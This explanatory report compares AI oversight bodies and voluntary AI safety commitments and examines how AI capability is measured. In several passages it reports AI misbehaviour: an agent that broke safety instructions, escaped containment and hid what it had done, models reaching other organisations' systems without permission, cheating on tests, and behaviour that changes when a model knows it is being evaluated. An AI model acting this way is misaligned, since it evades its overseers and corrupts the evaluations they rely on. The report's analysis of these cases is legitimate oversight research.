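Researchers had long thought that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, was capable of pursuing that goal, and was in surroundings that allowed it to. Bengio said that all three conditions had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions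 and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating uncertainty as reassurance.

The brief shows that the panel can respond to an event within months and name the company involved. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, compared the task with learning from incidents in aviation. But aviation investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and flight recorders, while the panel has no right to OpenAI's logs and can use only what companies publish or agree to share. Oweke adds that thematic briefs, the panel's quickest publications, receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

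In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel's brief treated the break-in mainly as a failure to align the model with human intentions, when the company's oversight had also failed. They fear that this makes corporate misconduct look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from ordinary legal liability. They also criticise the panel's "structural opacity".

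The criticism of the framing is partly fair. The panel did mention neglected security practices, but it called the training problem more serious. Both explanations could be correct, since a company can train an agent badly and also fail to contain it, but they lead to different audits. If training is to blame, an auditor would want to test the model, whereas if oversight failed, the auditor would first examine who at the company approved the evaluation and what precautions they took.

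### A dispute over the definition of AI

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had earlier found a similar problem in the July report by comparing its definition of AI with older ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but it dropped both phrases in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored the idea that people design a system's autonomy. The UN AI Panel described machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentioned neither designers nor objectives.

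Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI seem to come from nowhere, and that governments will copy the omission into their own policies. If he is right, the definition could weaken later audits, because a law that describes harm as something a machine does by itself may not identify whom to audit.

Other passages in the report weaken the charge. In one that Salvaggio quotes, the panel calls design and deployment decisions the main drivers of harm. In another, it notes that private firms make the choices about training data, safeguards and release. Bengio also said at the launch, two weeks before Salvaggio's article appeared, that humans develop the technology "under societal rules and incentives". The definition is still a weakness, but it does not represent the panel's whole view. The panel could fix it in the 2027 report by restoring a few words about who sets a system's objectives.

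### What the panels could do about a broken promise

If the developer in the earlier example kept quiet about its unfinished biological-weapons test, neither panel would have a way to find out. The UN AI Panel's mandate covers existing research and gives it no right to see company records. The International AI Safety Report can ask companies questions, but the companies don't have to answer.

If a journalist or an employee revealed the missing test, either panel could discuss it. The UN panel could devote a brief to it, as it did with the break-in at Hugging Face. But it could not order the company to produce its records or issue a formal finding that the company had broken its promise. According to its FAQ, the panel does not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

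The same limits apply to countries. No government has to tell the panel what it has done about AI safety, and the panel's broad statements about governments come from surveys conducted by others. Under the Paris Agreement, an expert team at least receives a report from each country and can list what is missing from it.

One of the panel's planned briefs, on AI governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness, would come closer to a review. It could show, for instance, whether companies that publish safety frameworks have fewer serious incidents. Governments could use that finding to decide which promises to demand, but not to check whether a particular company had kept one.

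The panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, so the General Assembly could in principle ask it to review promises. The panel would still need national laws or the companies' consent to get access to company files, because the Assembly's resolutions do not bind governments on such matters, let alone private firms.

### What influence can be shown so far?

The clearest sign of either panel's influence so far is that the UN AI Panel drew on the International AI Safety Report for several of its main conclusions, including the dilemma of having to act before the evidence is clear. Governments have also taken notice of both panels. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 safety report, and the United Nations (2026) held a General Assembly briefing on its own panel in June. Bengio said member states asked many questions there about countries that depend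 on AI systems built elsewhere.

Attention is weaker evidence of influence than a change in policy. Neither AI panel can yet show a series of official steps from its work to a new policy, like those that led from the IPCC's 1.5°C report to Britain's net-zero law. Two of the priorities Guterres named in Geneva, capacity and transparency, match themes in the UN panel's report, but he had promoted the panel from the start and may have chosen those priorities independently of the report.

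It is also early, since the UN panel's first report is only five months old and assessments tend to take effect slowly, as Mitchell, Clark and colleagues found. The government talks before the 2027 Dialogue will be the first real opportunity to trace the panel's influence, because any common understandings governments adopt can be compared with what the panel told them.

American opposition may limit that influence more than any flaw in the reports. By the panel's count, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. The US government could therefore do more than any other to require disclosure from the leading developers. China nominated an expert to the safety report's advisory panel and has two nationals on the UN panel. The United States voted against the UN panel's members and declined to back the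 safety report's 2026 edition, even though several of the largest American AI companies reviewed a draft.

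## What shared AI safety goals exist, and what happened when outsiders checked them?

The leading AI companies have made four main sets of voluntary promises that a review could check. They made the first to the White House in 2023 and the second to the British and South Korean governments in 2024. In autumn 2026, some signed an accord with President Trump, and six weeks later some joined several governments in a declaration in Paris.

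A promise is easy to check when it has an indicator, a deadline and a named party responsible for acting. To tell whether the promise changed anything, a reviewer also needs a baseline, a record of how things stood beforehand. National climate pledges usually have all four, but the AI commitments seldom do.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

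The companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means having people attack them to find dangerous weaknesses. They also promised to share information about risks and protect their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy to obtain the whole model. Other commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, and publish their models' abilities and limits. The last two were to study AI's risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

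The three-page text had no deadlines and did not explain how much red-teaming would be enough. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that never overtook its rivals could have signed without taking on any obligations. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own current best.

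A narrower promise from the same year was much easier to check. At the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the institute access by late April 2024. The shortfall came to light within six months because the institute knew what access it had received. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

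### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined by February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders could therefore check whether each company had published its framework on time.

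The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed one. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, so the developer that left its biological-weapons test unfinished would probably have broken that promise.

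But each company writes its own thresholds. It may also withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosing it would do disproportionate harm. Companies may change their approach later if they publicly explain why. So unlike a country renewing its climate pledge, a company can weaken its framework and still argue that it has followed the text.

### The Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the first of the four to include outside auditors for every signatory. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they are breaking into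 other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The two-page text created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarized the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

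The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the board committees need only "aim" to meet by that January date to review compliance.

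These are the most precise deadlines in any of the four sets, but they mostly concern preparations for an audit. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and each company will write its own standards. The auditor's report goes to the company's board, so the public might learn only that the company had hired an auditor. The deadlines also don't specify which records the auditor can see or which criteria it applies.

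### The Paris Call of November 2026

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies, so a reviewer would first have to establish who signed.

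Signatories to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. That could give reviewers comparable evidence for the first time. Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training.

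The promise about outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluators where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way consistent with existing practices, so a company that had never admitted an outside evaluator could claim to be keeping the promise. The declaration sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA told Stanciuc that it lacks teeth.

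Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. So far this is only a request. *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, published by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), traces his calls for AI controls back to 2017.

| | Who must act | What an outsider could look for | Deadline |
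|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Public reports on models; little else specified | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, more later | A safety framework with thresholds | February 2025 |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies | An internal team, an external auditor, a timetable and minimum standards | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
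| Paris Call, 2026 | Governments, researchers and companies, often jointly | Published evaluation findings and a shared repository | None |
| Guterres's call, 2026 | All countries | A global framework with independent oversight | November 2027 |

None of the shared safety goals has a baseline. If a company publishes a safety framework on time, a reviewer can confirm that it kept its promise but can't tell whether it would have written the same document without the promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework before the Seoul summit.

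### Scoring the White House commitments

Nobody was officially responsible for checking the 2023 commitments. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for MIT Technology Review, asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less evidence of information sharing or rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

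Wang and colleagues then examined all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using wording from the original text. For example, the commitment on model weights became three questions about whether the company keeps weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

The researchers searched documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

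The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments. A government that wanted this kind of review could avoid some of this disagreement by writing the indicators before companies sign the commitments.

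On average, companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir has a score of zero in the text and full marks in the table, but either figure is the lowest for any commitment. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws had the next lowest average, at 34%, and half the companies scored zero on it. Red-teaming averaged 35%.

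The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is misleading. Eight of the companies did not make image or audio models, so most of them met the commitment without doing anything. The eight that made such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of them already followed an industry standard for labelling content.

Every company earned the point for describing what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

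### Why Frontier Model Forum members scored higher

The six companies with the highest scores were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Each scored at least 66%, and they averaged 74%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

A small part of this gap, about 3 of the 34 percentage points, is circular. One indicator gives companies a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and they earned it largely through membership of the Forum. All six members had that point, but only one of the other ten companies did.

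Wang and colleagues also found that early signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September 2023. But six of the seven early signatories belong to the Forum, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, so signing early did not guarantee a high score. The Forum publishes guidance on keeping voluntary commitments, which may have helped its members. Most members are also very large or specialised developers, with staff to write the documents that earn points. Some of the other companies hardly develop models, so a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for them.

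### What the companies said they had done

At least eight companies have published their own accounts of how they met the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information because it had published details of its models' capabilities and limits. The researchers gave it credit for those documents under public reporting, but expected information sharing to go beyond published material. Salesforce cited its rewards programme for people who report security flaws, but didn't get the point because it had not stated that the programme covered its AI systems.

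Both disputes are more about what the promise meant than what the company did. Meta's reading is narrow but possible, since the original text asked companies only to "work toward information sharing". A formal review would need someone with the authority to decide what a promise means.

Wang and colleagues were more lenient in other cases, crediting any constructive step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its messaging services can prevent it from detecting abuse material. The researchers question whether commitments this vague mean much.

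Wang and colleagues also praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. The page makes a reviewer's work easier, though the company still decides what counts as keeping a promise. They recommend that governments require such reports, for example six months after companies sign commitments.

### Did companies publish the frameworks they promised in Seoul?

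The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to rate the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments. At the February 2025 deadline, it found that six had complied, four had partly complied and six had failed. It listed Meta, xAI and Mistral among those that had not fully complied (The Midas Project, 2025).

Others can partly check this result, because a framework is either public or not. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, listed frameworks from ten of the original 16 companies by March 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. The ten match those that Midas rated as at least partly compliant.

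Judging a framework's contents is harder. Some frameworks published for the deadline let the company relax its safeguards if competitors were taking greater risks. In the Seoul text, companies promise not to deploy a model whose risk is intolerable, with no exception for what competitors do, but they are allowed to change their approach. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether a framework with such a clause keeps the promise.

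The deadline also had no lasting effect on some of the companies that missed it. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that Mistral and Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, publish a full safety framework. Mistral signed the Paris Call four months later.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on their overall safety practices, whether or not they promised anything. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company and graded the company in each area. They could choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

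| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score 0.02 below the C+ boundary of 2.3, and xAI failed by 0.05. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven experts agreed or one harsh marker pulled a company below a boundary.

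All nine companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers their plans for managing AI that could escape human control. The best grade in this area was D+. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do.

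Adding the condition that competitors must pause too makes a company's promise to pause much harder to check. An outsider might be able to show that the company had crossed its own threshold and carried on, but if its competitors never pause, carrying on doesn't break the promise. The company might reasonably argue that it needs the condition because pausing alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival.

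### Objections to the Index

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and Mistral argues that its customers can then add whatever safety controls they need. It also sees a risk in a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone, and considers open models a check on their power because outsiders can examine them.

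Mistral has a point about some indicators. One measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder to prevent once users have the weights. But an open-model company can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral promised in Seoul to publish one.

Axios also notes that the institute has long advocated strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. A related problem is that two of the indicators credit companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against developing superintelligence. A company could have careful safety practices and still disagree with that statement. Two indicators out of 37 can't explain most of the differences between companies, but an official reviewer would need to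 leave them out.

Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and they had the four lowest scores. They may have had little to report, or had good practices that the reviewers never heard about.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that few had wanted to take part at first. The grades offer little evidence of that influence. Of the eight companies that appeared in the previous edition, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. But the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military work, so some grades may have fallen because the test changed.

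An older index, Ranking Digital Rights, provides some evidence that scorecards can be useful. It scores technology companies on how they treat users' rights. For a study cited by Wang and colleagues, Kogen interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information. This is evidence that the index influenced campaigners, who could in turn put pressure on companies.

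### Reports that companies write about themselves

In 2023 the G7 agreed the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as managing risks throughout a model's life and reporting publicly on its abilities. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system in which organisations describe how they follow the code, and 20 did so in the first round.

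These are the closest thing in AI to the biennial reports that countries file under the Paris Agreement. Companies answer a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes their answers on its website. But the answers are mostly descriptions, with no equivalent of a greenhouse gas inventory, and no team of outside experts examines them. A company can say that it tests its models thoroughly without reporting any results.

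The Future of Life Institute includes Hiroshima reporting among its indicators. Giving companies credit for taking part is reasonable because others can check a public statement. If the developer in the example had told the OECD that it tests every model for biological risks before release, an employee who knew about the unfinished test could show that this was false. Without such an employee, the report would make the company look more careful than it was.

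### One company, several ratings

The three sets of results for the companies that appear in more than one are hard to reconcile at first sight.

| Company | White House indicators met by end of 2024 | Safety framework on METR's list by March 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Yes | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | D+ |
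| xAI | Did not sign | Draft | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No | D- |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | F |

Meta satisfied two-thirds of the White House indicators, published a framework that Midas considered incomplete, and got a D+ from the Future of Life Institute. A newspaper could cite these results to call Meta either mostly compliant or close to failing.

The two assessments agree more on how the companies rank than on how high they score. Wang and colleagues and the institute both put OpenAI and Anthropic in the first two places, in opposite orders, followed by Google and then Meta. The scores differ mainly because Wang and colleagues gave a point for any adequate public evidence that a company had done something, while the institute's reviewers judged how well it had done it.

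Testing for dangerous weaknesses is the clearest example. Google and Meta each met two of Wang and colleagues' three red-teaming indicators, but in the institute's broader risk assessment category, Google DeepMind got a C+ and Meta a D+. Some of that difference may reflect what the companies did in the 17 months between the two cut-off dates. A yes-or-no indicator would also hide a difference in quality, because an afternoon of testing and a three-month study could earn the same point.

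Experts can consider quality when they grade, but another panel might give different grades. Scores based on yes-or-no indicators are easier for others to reproduce, but a company that understands the scoring can earn points by publishing a paragraph written to satisfy the indicators.

### Disclosure is different from safety

A zero from Wang and colleagues doesn't prove bad practice, since a company with excellent security might publish nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. The companies had promised public reporting, but they had not otherwise agreed to publish proof that they were keeping their commitments. Still, at least one company met each model-weight indicator with public documents, so most of the others could probably reveal more without much danger.

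A high score doesn't prove safety either. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming because its documents showed that testers had attacked its models and covered all the listed risks. Readers can't tell from the score what dangerous abilities the testers missed, or whether the company fixed everything they found.

The Future of Life Institute's index comes somewhat closer to measuring safety. Four of its 37 indicators use results from benchmark tests of the models themselves. Most of the others concern what a company has written, organised or disclosed. The institute's reviewers have no right to inspect company records, so the index is not an audit.

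Incident reports show that disclosure can be a misleading measure of safety. According to Mascellino, by September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. All three are among the four highest-rated companies in the index. Low-rated competitors may have had fewer incidents, or may only have reported fewer. Deducting points for every reported incident would give companies a reason not to report them, but rewarding reporting could rank a company with many accidents above one with none.

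## Can AI capability and safety be measured as emissions are?

Outside scorecards mostly count documents and disclosures because AI has no safety figure that works like a tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2). Test scores are exact and easy to chart, but they are a poor substitute because they have almost none of the five properties that make a tonne of CO2 useful to a reviewer.

### A tonne of CO2 and a test score

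Emissions have a common unit, the tonne of CO2, which has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a power station in Poland or a cement works in Brazil. Countries convert other gases to it with agreed factors, but each AI benchmark has its own scale. GPQA Diamond tests PhD-level science, while Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for AI. Both are scored as percentages, but there is no factor for converting a score on one into a score on the other.

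Tonnes of emissions can also be added together, which is why a global stocktake can work with national totals. Two AI models that each answer half the questions on a test correctly don't make a model that answers all of them, so adding up the scores of a country's models doesn't give a meaningful total.

Emissions can be compared across decades because a tonne emitted in 1990 is the same quantity as a tonne emitted today. The factors for converting other gases to CO2 do change. The IPCC valued a tonne of methane at 21 tonnes of CO2 in its second report and 28 in its fifth. But countries still know how much methane they emitted, so they can recalculate old totals. An AI benchmark score loses its meaning if later models have seen the questions, and recalculating it doesn't fix the problem.

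In its 2021 report, the IPCC estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the world by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C. Nobody can make a similar estimate of how much harm follows from an AI model's ten-point gain on a mathematics test. Scientists can also check reported emissions against measurements of the air, but a tester who doubts a benchmark score can only run the benchmark again.

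Even the points on a single test are unequal. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, whereas one more point on an AI benchmark could reflect a small improvement or a very large one. A higher score usually shows that a model is better, but not by how much. A reviewer could use such scores to rank models but not to report that the world was halfway to a goal.

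### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the AI measure closest to a physical quantity. Operations are a common unit and can be summed. Inspectors could check a developer's figure against its chips, electricity bills and cloud provider's records.

The number of operations used to train a model is only loosely linked to the harm it could cause. Ho and colleagues cite estimates implying that the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Bengio and colleagues add that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A model can therefore become much more capable while the number of operations recorded for its initial training stays the same.

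Total training compute can also mislead. Ten models trained with 10²⁵ operations each use as much computing as one trained with 10²⁶, but the single large model will probably have abilities that none of the ten has. In the inventory formula, training compute is an activity figure, like tonnes of coal, but it has no stable equivalent of an emission factor.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to express AI capability in human working time. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared METR's chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising CO2 that Charles Keeling began in Hawaii in 1958. Nguyen and Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) reply that Keeling's curve plots direct measurements of a physical quantity, whereas METR's chart plots statistical estimates.

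The estimates start with a set of tasks that a computer can score. METR's chart used 228 such tasks until May 2026, ranging from looking up a fact to training a small AI model. Professional software engineers made timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of one, two and four hours is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

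Each AI model then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and the scoring program records success or failure. The time the model takes doesn't count. METR fits a curve to the results:

**ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)**

Here *t* is the time a skilled person takes to complete a task, and *p* is the model's chance of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%. At that point the left side is zero, so log₂(*t*) equals α ÷ β.

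Suppose a model has an α of 3.6 and a β of 0.6, with time in minutes. Then log₂(*t*) is 6, so its time horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same curve gives it an 80% chance of success on tasks of only about 13 minutes.

The gap between estimates at the two reliability levels can be even larger. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, was 14 and a half hours at 50% reliability and about one hour at 80%. Someone who wanted to hand work to the model would care more about the 80% figure.

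### The November 2026 results

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold each year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025.

METR also gave the models work that requires judgement. When the models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but there is no equally clear figure for it.

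Developers can train models most effectively on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. A chart of AI performance on checkable tasks could therefore overstate how quickly AI is improving in general.

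### Where the time horizon falls short

A model with a 27-hour time horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. Code can pass every test and still be too untidy for a company to use.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap comes from the projection, which used estimates derived from other benchmarks instead of METR's direct measurements. The rest suggests that ordinary research work is messier than test tasks.

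Equal steps on the chart aren't equally difficult for AI either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI and found little difference between tasks that take a person two minutes and those that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow a regular pattern. The method can also fail outside software. When METR tried it on questions about videos, the time a person needed was a poor guide to whether a model would succeed.

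The human timings are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results with different assumptions about the human attempts. Counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. It could still change if METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

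When METR (2026) adopted a new set of tasks in January, it acknowledged a slight change in "the quantity being estimated". The estimated time horizon of one 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from nine minutes to four, although the model had not changed. METR could retest old models on the new tasks, much as a country recalculates earlier emissions after changing its method, but this works only while those models remain available.

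| | Tonne of CO2 | Benchmark score | Training compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common unit | Yes | No | Yes, operations | Yes, human working time |
| Adds up | Yes | No | Yes, though risk doesn't | No |
| Stable meaning | Yes | Only while questions stay secret and hard | Operations do, the capability they buy doesn't | Partly, depends on the tasks |
| Known link to harm | Yes, as a range | No | Weak | Weak |
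| Independent physical check | Air measurements | No | Chips and electricity | No |

### Six reasons to distrust test results

The tests themselves have problems that a better unit would not solve. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists six in its July report, and newer evidence confirms most of them.

Companies largely design their own safety tests and choose most of what governments see, and outside evaluators also work on the companies' terms. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers can't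 retrace METR's reasoning.

A model may also have memorised the answers, because many benchmarks are on the internet, where developers collect training data. In 2024 researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school mathematics problems to match a popular public test. Some models did several percentage points worse on the new problems, though the leading models scored about the same on both. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks taken from public projects, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions. Keeping questions secret reduces this problem, but it stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are good.

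Other tests have become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 95% has a margin of error of about three points. If another model scores 97%, the difference could be due to chance. METR had the same problem in January, when its test suite contained few tasks that the newest models could not do.

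The panel's fourth problem is deception. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and considers its counts a minimum because the monitor may miss cases. A configuration mistake made one test impossible, and a model tried so persistently to cheat on it that it set off a security alert. A score from a test like this could measure a model's skill at the task, its skill at cheating, or both.

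Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has become harder to dismiss since the panel reported. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model does what its developers and users intend, in 96% of cases. UK AISI published the result in December, alongside its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

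In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the model's behaviour changed. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to discount a good result slightly or almost entirely.

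A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a behaviour test. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. Earlier evidence about models' conduct was more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, although two Claude models could tell an evaluation from real use.

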